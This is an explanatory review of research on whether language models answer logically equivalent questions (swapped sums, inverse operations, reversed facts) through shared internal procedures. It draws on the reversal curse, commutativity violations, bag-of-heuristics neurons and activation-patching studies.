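# Consistency across logically equivalent questions as evidence of shared procedures in language models

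## Equivalent questions and what a shared procedure would be

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a passage continues, and it answers a question by continuing it. Its answers to closely related questions do not always agree. For example, a model may get 58 + 37 right and 37 + 58 wrong, or name a celebrity's mother but fail to name that mother's child. Researchers have taken such disagreements as evidence about whether one internal rule produces both answers or each answer has its own source. This inference from behaviour to mechanism depends on what makes two questions equivalent and what would make two computations the same.

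Two questions are equivalent when their correct answers follow from the same fact or rule by logic alone. A violation is a pair of equivalent questions in which the model gets one right and the other wrong. Violations are not rare. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that some models broke the rule a + b = b + a on as many as a fifth of test pairs. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that OpenAI's GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, when given the parent, could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time.

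### Three kinds of equivalence

A swapped pair is two questions that differ only in the order of the operands (the numbers an operation works on), such as 37 + 58 and 58 + 37. Both questions have the same answer, so f(a, b) = f(b, a). The swap only reorders the inputs of one function, so a machine that can add already has what it needs to answer both.

A model can also agree on swapped pairs because it ignores the order of the inputs. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to fill the gaps in tables of equations whose numbers appeared only as arbitrary symbols. Operations that give the same result in either order, such as x + y and x² + y², tended to need less training data than similar ones such as x − y. Power and colleagues suspected that this was partly due to the architecture, because a transformer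 can easily learn a symmetric function by ignoring the signal that marks each symbol's position. A network that ignores order gives the same answer to both questions whatever it computes, even when that answer is wrong.

An inverse pair consists of questions about opposite operations, such as 7 × 8 and 56 ÷ 8. Division is a different function g, related to multiplication f by g(f(a, b), b) = a. A printed multiplication table contains the answers to both questions, but a reader has to look them up differently. To find the product, the reader goes to row 7 and column 8 and reads 56. To find the quotient, the reader looks along row 8 for 56 and then reads the number at the top of that column. A child could master looking up products and still not know how to find quotients, even though the table has no gaps or contradictions.

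Questions about the same fact can also differ in direction. Suppose a model's training text says that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. The forward question follows the order of the text, giving A (Cruise) and asking for B (Pfeiffer). The reverse question, "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?", gives B and asks for A. The reversal curse is the failure of a model trained on "A is B" to answer the reverse question.

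How much of a sentence has to change in a reversal depends on the relation. "Is married to" is symmetric, so the sentence stays true when the two names are swapped. "Is the mother of" is not symmetric, so a correct reversal also has to replace it with its converse, "is the child of". Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) therefore treat "A is B" and "B is A" as shorthand in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*. They are interested in whether a model can answer a meaningful reverse question whose answer follows from the fact it learned.

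The reverse question may also have more correct answers, since Cruise has only one mother but she may have several children. Berglund and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4 ten times to name any child of the parent and counted at least one correct answer as a success. Without such an allowance, lower accuracy on reverse questions could be due to the number of possible answers as much as to the direction of the question.

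### What would count as a shared procedure

A shared procedure is a single internal computation that produces the answers to two equivalent questions. The usual alternatives are heuristics and stored facts. A heuristic is a narrow internal rule that favours certain answers when the input matches some pattern, such as "if both numbers are odd, favour even answers". A stored fact links one cue to one answer, such as the string "37 + 58" to the number 95, and doesn't help with other cues.

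A shared procedure need not contain any arithmetic. A lookup table for adding two numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries if it lists every ordered pair. A system that puts the smaller number first before looking up the sum needs only 5,050 entries, and it uses the same one for 37 + 58 and 58 + 37. It has a shared procedure for every swapped pair but still no rule for addition. Whether two questions share a computation is therefore a separate matter from whether that computation extends to new numbers.

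Common storage also doesn't guarantee a common procedure. A telephone directory lists each number once, but because it is sorted by name, finding the number for a name is quick and finding the name for a number is very slow. For facts in a model, *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) contrasts storing a fact and its reverse together, as one direction-agnostic concept, with storing them as two separate entries. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) similarly hypothesize that ordinary training tends to split a single skill, such as how to add numbers, into disconnected pieces that the network uses in different contexts, much as untidy software repeats the same code in several files.

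### Four combinations of behaviour and mechanism

Answers can be consistent or inconsistent, and the mechanism behind them shared or separate. Simple adding machines can illustrate all four combinations.

| | Shared procedure | Separate mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent answers** | One adder that reads both inputs correctly | A lookup table with one entry for 37 + 58 and another for 58 + 37, both 95 |
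| **Inconsistent answers** | One adder that reads a final 8 in its second input as a 3: 37 + 58 gives 90, 58 + 37 gives 95 | Two adders, of which the one for sums that begin with the smaller number drops the carry: 37 + 58 gives 85, 58 + 37 gives 95 |

Both machines in the lower row fail on 37 + 58 and succeed on 58 + 37, so counting violations alone cannot distinguish them. Some faults produce no violation. The misreading adder computes 18 + 28 as 18 + 23 and 28 + 18 as 28 + 13, so it returns the same wrong answer, 41, for both.

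Larger samples help because they can reveal patterns in the errors. The misreading adder fails when the second number ends in 8, and the pair of adders fails when the first number is smaller and the sum needs a carry. A lookup table could contain exactly the same wrong entries, but it could not cover every pair of twenty-digit numbers. There are about 10⁴⁰ such pairs, far more than any model could list, so correct answers to a random sample of them would be strong evidence that something in the model computes the sums, though not that the model uses only one procedure.

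### Inside a language model

A model reads text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or, in some models, whole numbers of up to three digits. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters of the network, to raise the probability of each token given the tokens before it. Training on the sentence "A is B" therefore gives the model practice predicting B from A. The reverse question requires predicting A from B, which, as Jeon and colleagues point out, the sentence does not directly reinforce.

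The software running a model often draws each token at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. In some tests, Yan and colleagues drew ten answers to each question, which helps separate persistent violations from those caused by random sampling.

Attention is the part of a transformer that carries information from one token's position to another's. In most language models, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. In the prompt "37 + 58 =", the internal state at 58 can reflect the 37, but the state at 37 cannot reflect the 58. Swapping the numbers swaps these roles. An addition procedure shared by both orders would have to receive them at some later position, in a form it can treat the same way.

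Between rounds of attention come feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, describe the neurons in these layers as memories that pair a pattern with an output. Leaving out constant terms, the layer computes

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ

Here x is the state at one position, each row of K is a pattern, mᵢ is how strongly x matches pattern i after the non-linear function f is applied, and vᵢ is the output that neuron i contributes in proportion to mᵢ. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model and collected the passages that activated each one most. Human annotators found at least one recognisable pattern for every neuron. One neuron, for example, responded to text that ended in a time range. But a single neuron rarely determines a prediction. A typical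 input activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the same decomposition.

Some of these neurons behave as arithmetic heuristics. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports a neuron in Llama3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, that fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the probability of answers in that range. A similar neuron for the range of a sum would fire equally on 37 + 58 and 58 + 37, but one that fires when the first number is even would fire only on 58 + 37. The two orders of a sum can therefore share some heuristics and not others, so sharing is a matter of degree.

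A model can also draw on information in its weights, which comes from training, or in its context, which is the prompt. In a sum, the operands are in context and any rule of addition is in the weights. The name of Cruise's mother has to come from the weights unless the prompt supplies it. Where the information comes from matters for reversals. When Berglund and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, on invented facts in one order, accuracy on the reverse questions was close to zero. When the facts were in the prompt instead, almost every version reversed them with 100% accuracy. Failing to reverse a fact from weights therefore does not show that a model is unable to draw the inference.

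### Circuits and activation patching

A circuit is the subset of a model's components responsible for most of its performance on a given task. To test a proposed arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activity of everything outside it with average values. The circuit alone accounted for 96% of the model's performance on their measure.

Activation patching, the standard way to find such components, measures a component's causal effect by replacing its activity in one run with its activity from another. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activity. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one component's activity with the saved value. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, the component carries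 information about the landmark.

Copying activity from a successful run into a failing one shows which components are sufficient to restore the right answer, while copying in the other direction shows which are necessary to maintain it. The two tests can give different results because, if either of two components is enough by itself, disabling one changes nothing. Some models also have backup components that become active only when others fail.

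For equivalent questions, the choice of runs matters because patching detects only components whose activity differs between the two prompts. Copying activity between 37 + 58 and 58 + 37 would identify components that respond to order but miss an adder that treats both orders alike. To find the adder, a researcher could patch each order with activity from a sum with a different answer, such as 21 + 17, and compare which components matter. Some overlap would still be uninformative, since even two separate procedures would both have to end by producing the token 95. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), strong evidence for a circuit requires several interventions that agree: patching restores the behaviour, removal destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

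### The four combinations in trained networks

One clear case of consistent answers from a shared procedure comes from modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks on a clock with 59 hours. The networks came to represent each number as a point on a circle. Some then used a method that Zhong and colleagues named Pizza: take the midpoint of the two operands' points, and work out the answer from the direction in which the midpoint lies. The midpoint of a and b is also the midpoint of b and a. Pizza scores each candidate answer c by

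|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is a fixed multiple of 2π/59, and exchanging a and b leaves the score unchanged. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in one such network, this formula explained about 99% of the variation in its outputs. The formula for the rival Clock method, which adds the two angles, explained about 75%.

Clock scores are symmetric too, so consistency on swapped pairs cannot show which method a network uses. The number of procedures also depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) presents Clock and Pizza as versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. The useful level for a swapped pair is a concrete one, where the question is whether the same components perform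 the same computation in both orders.

Consistent answers can come from separate mechanisms, as Kumar and colleagues found when they compared two networks that draw the same skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns a colour, so a pixel and its mirror image are like equivalent questions. One network came from Picbreeder, an experiment in open-ended evolutionary search, and the other was conventionally trained to reproduce the finished image. The pictures match, but the conventionally trained network uses separate pathways to produce the two halves of the face. Because this is a toy image network, the result does not show that such separation is common in language models.

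*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes a case of inconsistent answers with shared machinery, this time in language models given the same arithmetic in symbols, words or code. Its experiments copied the activity of neurons common to the formats from matched runs in words or code into failed runs in symbols. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. The formats evidently share neurons that are sufficient to produce the answer. It is less certain that they share the whole calculation, because the activity of a late neuron copied from a successful run already carries the results of earlier steps. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this limit for restorative patching in general.

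Inconsistent answers that come from storing facts separately are most likely in networks early in training. Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, followed small networks that first memorised their training sums and only later gave matching outputs for x + y and y + x. They compared the full probability distributions over answers, which can differ even when both top answers are right. Across 20 runs per task, the runs that reached perfect accuracy on unseen examples were exactly those whose disagreement fell below a characteristic level. The orderly internal arrangement of the numbers usually became visible only after the outputs agreed.

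## The view that inconsistent answers reveal separate heuristics

A child who has learned column addition writes one number under the other and adds digit by digit. It makes no difference which number goes on top. On one view of language models, the same should hold for any system that runs the addition algorithm, so a model that gets 58 + 37 right and 37 + 58 wrong is not running it. Yan and colleagues defend this view. They define a rule as a generalisable algorithm that applies consistently to all valid inputs, and they count a model as grasping a rule only if it still performs well, and still respects the rule's mathematical properties, under new conditions. For swapped pairs, this means that the model should give the correct sum S about the same probability in both orders:

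P(S | a + b) ≈ P(S | b + a)

Sun (2025) similarly argues in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* that if a model had learned that the order of operands doesn't matter in addition, it could swap them before adding. It should therefore be equally accurate in both orders and use the same circuit for both.

The first step of the argument is that models lack the rule, because a system with the rule would treat both orders alike and models do not. The second is that models match patterns, because something must produce their many correct answers. Neither step is conclusive. The adder that misreads a final 8 runs a single algorithm and still fails on 37 + 58, so a violation rules out only algorithms whose errors do not depend on order. A model might also have the rule and apply it only some of the time, rather than match patterns. Violations alone therefore do not establish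 the view. Yan and colleagues added further behavioural tests, and Nikankin and colleagues looked inside models for the mechanism that produces the answers.

### Violations in seven models

Yan and colleagues built a set of 100,000 sums with operands from 0 to just under 2⁶⁴. The set includes all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, random pairs of equal length from 3 to 20 digits, and extra samples of very large numbers. Each sum also appears with its operands swapped, which makes 50,000 pairs of sums. The researchers prompted the models to think step by step and put the final answer in a box. Most models answered each question ten times, but a few, including GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered only a tenth of the questions, once each.

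The abstract refers to 12 leading models, but the violation counts cover seven, all from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. A violation counted only if it appeared in at least five of ten samples or, on a stricter count, in all ten. Temperature controls randomness. At 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and at 0.7 it sometimes picks others. The table gives violations out of 50,000 pairs, with a dash where the team did not run the test.

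| Model | Accuracy on all sums | Temperature 0, at least 5 of 10 | Temperature 0, all 10 | Temperature 0.7, at least 5 of 10 | Temperature 0.7, all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 33.0% | 11,918 | 4,783 | 1,678 | 1 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 43.3% | 13,324 | 4,546 | 3,232 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0% | 7,442 | 3,402 | 3,961 | 151 |
| Llama3-70B | 69.2% | – | – | 5,402 | 432 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 72.6% | – | – | 4,546 | 253 |
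| Llama3.3-70B | 79.6% | – | – | 5,086 | 1,771 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.1% | – | – | 812 | 25 |

These counts do not always match the paper's text. Yan and colleagues write that models violate the rule in up to 20% of cases, but the highest count, 13,324, is 26.6% of the pairs. The 20% is probably a rounded average, since the three small models average 21.8% in the same column. The text also reports 4,243 and 52 persistent violations, which are averages over the same three models. The individual counts behind the 52 range from 1 to 151. The abstract gives the models' accuracy on ordinary sums as 73.8–99.8%, but four of the seven models in the table fall below that range.

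The results at temperature 0 are hard to interpret. A model that always picks the most probable token should give the same answer all ten times, so both thresholds should produce the same count, but the looser count is more than twice the stricter one for all three models. Tiny rounding differences between runs can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, so many of these violations may come from near-ties. At temperature 0.7, the two small Llama models have almost no pairs that they always get right in one order and always get wrong in the other. Llama3.3-70B has 1,771 such pairs (3.5%), far more than random sampling alone would produce, which is the best evidence in the table for a lasting difference between the two orders.

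At the looser threshold, Llama3-70B has three times as many violations as Llama3-8B, and Yan and colleagues interpret such increases as a sign that larger models don't necessarily understand more. But a model that usually gets a sum wrong in both orders can rarely break the rule. In the Qwen family, the number of violations also falls with size, from 3,961 to 812. The table omits Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate model in the study. It got 99.81% of its sums right, so even if each error broke a different pair, it would violate the rule in only 0.38% of pairs.

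### Accuracy by length

Column addition repeats the same step for each digit, and each step is another chance to make a mistake, so a model that uses it should do no better on long numbers than on short ones. Yan and colleagues report that many models' accuracy instead drops for numbers of 4 to 6 digits, recovers for 8 to 10 digits and then drops again, which they interpret as a sign of separate heuristics for separate lengths. However, the figures for Qwen2.5-7B fit this pattern poorly. Its accuracy falls steadily from 99.6% at two digits to 79.2% at nine, stays near 79% up to thirteen, and then declines to 51.5% at nineteen. The only clear recovery is at twenty digits, to 57.7%.

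Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, derived the curve that a single noisy procedure should produce. They assume that small errors in attention accumulate as the model processes more tokens, and that the answer goes wrong once the total passes a threshold. Accuracy then depends on the length c and two fitted numbers: a noise rate r, and the number q of directions in which an error can plausibly go. For q = 2, their formula reduces to

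accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

With r = 0.001, accuracy is above 99.9% for 10 digits, about 67% for 30 and about 10% for 100, and it never rises with length.

Raju and Netrapalli compared this prediction with three models from 2025 that write out their reasoning before answering. On plain addition, the accuracy of DeepSeek R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the predicted curve, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were so erratic that the formula failed completely. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Pro was using different algorithms for numbers of different lengths. When they prompted it to split each number into digits and follow one fixed procedure, its accuracy also followed the curve. This supports the idea that one model can use several methods, though those methods could be whole algorithms instead of narrow heuristics. The other two models' errors were consistent with a single imperfect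 procedure, although other mechanisms could also produce a smooth decline in accuracy.

### Letters in place of digits

In another test, Yan and colleagues replaced the digits with letters. In one of their ten codes, the letters u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c stand for 0 to 9, so 37 + 58 becomes iy + vr and the answer is cv. They reasoned that someone who knows the rule of addition can apply it in any notation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99.81% with digits to 7.51% with letters, and GPT-4o's fell from 93.39% to 9.59%. Several models did better with letters than the 7.5% maximum given in the abstract. DeepSeek-V3 reached 16.14%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with its reasoning mode on reached 55.99%.

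A test like this also measures how well a model can apply a new code. *Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) divides a similar task into translating the symbols and then adding. Yan and colleagues' prompt supplies an addition table for the letters, instructions for column addition and two worked examples, but does not state which digit each letter replaces. The model has to line up two strings of letters, look up each column in a table of 55 entries and carry where necessary, for up to 20 columns. The table lists each pair of letters in one order only, so a model that needs d + a has to find it under a + d.

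One failed lookup can make the whole answer wrong. A model that handles each column correctly 90% of the time would get only about 12% of 20-column sums right. Qwen2.5-7B got 55% of letter sums right for numbers of one to three digits (29% in a second table in the paper), 24% for four to six and less than 1% for eighteen to twenty. For a small Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek R1, overall accuracy fell from 53% with digits to 11% with letters. Another model graded its written solutions, and its score for adding the digits in each column fell only from 46% to 40%. The Llama model evidently still followed much of the procedure with letters, even though it got few final answers right.

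A harder version of the test used digits to stand for other digits, for example by swapping 0 and 1. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the shortest sums dropped to 1.3%. The steps are the same as with letters, but the usual meaning of each digit interferes. This is good evidence that digits trigger learned responses that the model cannot easily suppress. Those responses could belong to many heuristics or to one adder that accepts only ordinary digits as input.

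De Leeuw and colleagues found another kind of interference. They encoded the sum 34825 + 6071 so that it read as a question about the capital of France. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 sometimes answered such questions instead of calculating, while GPT-4o always recognised the sum. A model that answers "Paris" has misidentified the task but may still be able to add.

Yan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on each notation. Training on digits raised its accuracy with digits from 83% to 97% but left its accuracy with letters at zero. Training on letters raised its accuracy with letters from under 1% to 31% but reduced its accuracy with digits to zero. They conclude that ordinary training of this kind reinforces patterns specific to a notation. The failure to transfer fits that conclusion, but the drop to zero with digits may also reflect damage to existing skills or a habit of answering in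 letters.

### Supplying the rule

If models only lack the rule, stating it in the prompt might help. Yan and colleagues gave six models three versions of instructions for column addition, with worked examples, and report that performance got worse. They put the loss at 29.49% in the abstract and at up to 81.2% in the conclusion. The supporting table gives scores for carrying and for adding digits, not for final answers. Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.5% on carrying without the rule and 38.3%, 55.1% and 41.5% with the three versions. The average drop is about 29.5 points, which is probably the source of the figure in the abstract. Llama3-8B scored 15.9% without the rule and 8.4%, 15.4% and 16.7% with it, so one version slightly raised its score.

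In another prompt, Yan and colleagues asked the models to explain addition before doing it. They reported that this kept performance near its original level, but in their table Llama3.2-11B improved from 17.4% to 27.5% on carrying, while Qwen1.5-7B fell from 47.4% to 7.5%.

On one interpretation, stating the rules harms performance because the models fail to turn a rule into a procedure and fall back on familiar patterns. But the ordinary prompt already told the models to work step by step, so the experiment compares a method the model chose with one imposed on it. A model may do worse with the imposed method because it follows long instructions badly, so the drop in performance gives little information about the method it normally uses.

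### A bag of heuristics in Llama3-8B

Nikankin and colleagues studied that method by giving Llama3-8B bare problems such as "226 − 68 =", with operands from 0 to 300, and examining how it produced the next token. Each number was a single token, and the model could not write out steps. It got 97% of additions right.

They began by locating the components that matter, patching one attention head (a unit within an attention layer) or one feed-forward layer at a time with its activity from a problem with a different answer. With r as the original answer and r′ as the other, they measured the effect as

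E = ½ [(P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r)]

where P is the probability of an answer before patching and P\* the probability after it. E is large when the copied activity makes r less likely or r′ more likely.

Very few attention heads had a large effect, and six were enough for addition. One head copies the first operand to the position of the equals sign, another copies the second operand, and a third copies the operator. Feed-forward layers then combine this information. The circuit has a faithfulness of 0.96, which means it accounts for 96% of the model's performance as measured by how strongly it favours the correct answer, not by the share of problems it solves.

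To find where the answer first appears, Nikankin and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to read it from the model's internal state at each layer and position. The classifiers succeeded only at the equals sign, from layer 16 of 32 onwards, so the researchers narrowed their search to the feed-forward layers in the second half of the model. By patching the neurons in these layers one at a time, they found that about 200 per layer (1.5%), or roughly 3,200 in total, were enough to reproduce most of the behaviour for each of the four operations.

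They then plotted each neuron's activity against the two operands and sorted the neurons by the patterns they saw:

- **Range:** an operand or the result lies in an interval, such as 150 to 180.
- **Remainder:** an operand or the result leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 when divided by 5.
- **Digit pattern:** an operand or the result has certain digits, such as a 6 in the tens place.
- **Identical operands:** both numbers are the same.
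- **Several results:** the answer is one of a few unrelated numbers. This type applies only to division.

A neuron counted as matching a heuristic if at least 60% of the problems the heuristic should cover were among those the neuron responded to most. By this test, 91% of the important neurons matched at least one heuristic. Some matches would be easy to find, since the researchers chose the types of heuristic by eye and allowed many ranges, remainders and digit patterns.

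Heuristics can produce the right answer together even if none identifies it alone. For 226 − 68, a neuron for results from 150 to 180 raises the score of every number in that range, and a neuron for results ending in 8 would raise the scores of 158, 168 and 178. If enough neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, it gets the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" because the rules work together without a fixed order.

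Two knockout experiments tested whether the model relies on these heuristics. In the first, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one heuristic and compared accuracy on 100 problems it should apply to and 100 it should not. Accuracy on the problems it should apply to fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, more than on the others. In the second, they switched off the neurons of the heuristics that should apply to a particular problem. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons from heuristics that should not apply. The labels therefore predict which neurons the model needs for a given problem, which is far stronger evidence that it uses the heuristics than the labels alone.

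The model made errors because its heuristics supported the correct answer too weakly, not because they were missing. Problems it got wrong had, on average, more matching heuristic neurons than problems it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support.

Whether such a mechanism counts as an algorithm depends partly on how it is described. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) describes skills that the model represents in parallel rather than a unified algorithm. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports that information progresses in an orderly way through the layers of the instruction-trained Llama3-8B as it adds longer numbers, and presents this as evidence that the model computes answers rather than recalling them. These descriptions are compatible, because a model can compute new answers through an orderly series of layers and still use many narrow rules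 for much of the final computation.

Nikankin and colleagues also report that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it. This figure overstates the separation. It comes from an average overlap of 54% between the neuron sets of two operations, where overlap means the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either set. For two sets of n neurons with s in common,

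s / (2n − s) = 0.54, so s ≈ 0.70n

On average, about 70% of the neurons important for one operation are also important for any given other operation, so at most about 30% can be unique to the first.

### What the heuristics predict for swapped sums

If a model adds numbers using a bag of heuristics, their order could affect its answer. This is an inference from the mechanism, not a result that Nikankin and colleagues report.

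Two of the paper's four example addition neurons depend only on the sum, so the order of the operands doesn't affect them. One responds to sums from 240 to 270, and the other to sums with a 6 in the tens place. A third neuron responds when either operand leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The fourth responds to small operands, but it matches the range from 0 to 50 only for the first operand.

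Each answer c gets a score from every neuron, equal to the neuron's activity times its weight for c. Let fᵢ be the activity of neurons that respond to the first operand and gⱼ the activity of those that respond to the second. When the operands change places, the contribution of neurons that respond only to the result cancels out, leaving

score(c; a, b) − score(c; b, a) = Σᵢ [fᵢ(a) − fᵢ(b)] vᵢ(c) + Σⱼ [gⱼ(b) − gⱼ(a)] vⱼ(c)

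where vᵢ(c) and vⱼ(c) are the weights for c. The difference disappears if every first-operand neuron has an equally strong counterpart for the second operand. Otherwise the scores change with the order, and a violation occurs if the change lifts a wrong answer above the right one in one order only.

If a model adds using separate heuristics, reversing the operands should change its answer most often when the correct answer scores only slightly higher than the alternatives. Switching off neurons that respond to an even first operand should impair the model more on 58 + 37 than on 37 + 58, while switching off neurons that respond to sums between 90 and 100 should affect both about equally. The prediction of equal effects is less certain, because a neuron that appears to respond to the sum must still compute it from operands that arrive through separate attention heads, and it may do so slightly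 better in one order.

A model that relies on heuristics like these can still pass nearly every consistency test. Llama3-8B gets 97% of these small additions right, so at most about 6% of swapped pairs can get inconsistent answers.

The same heuristics may not explain the violations that Yan and colleagues counted. Sums of numbers below 100 make up only about 5,000 of their 50,000 pairs, so most of the 13,324 violations by Llama3.1-8B must involve longer numbers. Those numbers span several tokens, and the models could write out intermediate steps. The count would not distinguish an error in those steps from an imbalance between neurons.

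Sun compared accuracy and circuits in Google's Gemma-2-2B. Sun divided addition into 64 subtasks by the length of each number, from one to eight digits. For each subtask, Sun disrupted each of about 79,000 connections in the model, ranked them by how much performance changed, and then compared the rankings across subtasks. Subtasks with a longer first number formed a different group from those with a longer second number. The model was generally more accurate when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

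These results link a difference in behaviour to a difference inside the model, which a count of violations cannot do. However, the link is a correlation, and the number of groups depends on how similar two rankings must be to count as one group. A correlation cutoff of 0.6 gave about five groups, while a cutoff of 0.4 put all 64 subtasks in one, which Sun takes as a sign of a common core of components. Some internal difference is also expected even with a shared adder, because attention has to fetch the longer number from a different place in the prompt.

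### From sums to reversed facts

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) lists the reversal curse among the evidence for pattern matching. On the paper's account, a model that learns the fact "A is B" but not "B is A" has encoded an association rather than a logical relationship.

Their own experiment tests pattern matching the opposite way, using questions that look alike but have different answers. They took 30 well-known riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. Without extended reasoning, nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People answered 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones correctly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and fail on the altered version. The results are strong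 evidence that familiar wording can lead a model to give a remembered answer, but they do not show how models store facts.

The inference from sums to facts is also weaker than it looks, because the operands of a sum are in the prompt, and models that fail to reverse facts from their weights can usually reverse facts that the prompt supplies. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) accordingly attributes arithmetic errors mainly to heuristics and limited numerical precision, and the reversal curse to training that runs in one direction.

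Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) challenge the extended view more directly in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. They note that the reversal curse is commonly taken to show that models memorise facts and do not capture higher-level rules. They added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data of a one-billion-parameter model. These sentences contain no information about who is related to whom, yet the model's success on reverse questions rose from near zero to 50%. It still failed half the time, but its earlier failure did not mean that such a model cannot learn to reverse a fact.

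## The view that one procedure exists but is not always used

When a model answers only one of two equivalent questions correctly, it may lack a procedure for the other question, or it may have one that the question fails to trigger. For example, a person who can add but knows no Italian will answer 37 + 58 correctly but would need a translation to answer "trentasette più cinquantotto". On this view, many of a language model's inconsistent answers arise in the same way, because the model has one procedure for sums that some ways of asking don't trigger.

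A model that has the procedure can still answer wrongly if it gives the procedure the wrong numbers, picks the wrong operation, or lets some other process determine the answer. The adder that misreads a final 8, for example, adds correctly but starts from the wrong input. Wrong answers can look the same whether the procedure is intact or missing, so distinguishing the two requires an intervention inside the model. Correcting the faulty step should let the model finish the calculation by itself if the procedure is intact, but correcting earlier steps should have no effect if it is missing. Researchers have mainly looked for such evidence by keeping the calculation fixed and changing the format of the question.

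### One calculation in symbols, code and words

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Sharath Naganna, Tanvir Ahmed Sijan and Uddipta Kalita gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations written as symbols, Python code and word problems. Every answer was a single token, so the models could not write out steps. Their accuracy on 2,520 multiplications with answers up to 999 varied greatly with the format.

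| Model | Symbols | Python code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

For at least half of the products, the smallest model answered correctly when the problem was written as code and incorrectly when it was written in symbols. It evidently had some way of producing the correct answers, and the question is whether it uses the same one when the problem is in symbols.

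To find the neurons involved, Naganna and colleagues used only problems that the model solved. They took 200 for each operation and format, half to rank neurons and half to test them. They used simple classifiers to locate where the answer appears. In Llama-3-8B, these first identified the answer correctly more than half the time at layer 19 of 32, in all three formats. They therefore studied feed-forward neurons from layer 16 onwards, at the final position of the prompt. They used a fast approximation to pick 2,000 candidates per layer, then patched each candidate separately and kept the 200 with the largest effect on the answer.

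The neurons that appeared on the lists for all three formats formed the shared set, which contained 784 neurons for addition in Llama-3-8B. If it came from the full lists of 200 per layer, that is about a quarter of each list. Three random selections of 200 neurons per layer would be expected to share less than one neuron in total across all 16 layers. The proportion shared was highest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and then declined, so the most important neurons were the most widely shared.

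Naganna and colleagues ran two tests of whether the shared neurons matter. In the first, they replaced the activity of all other late feed-forward neurons with average values. For addition and subtraction, the shared neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right answer once the lists included 100 to 500 neurons per layer, while multiplication and division required longer lists. In the second, they replaced only the activity of the shared neurons, and the preference collapsed quickly. Replacing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The shared neurons are thus sufficient and necessary in a limited sense, because attention and all the earlier layers kept working normally in both tests.

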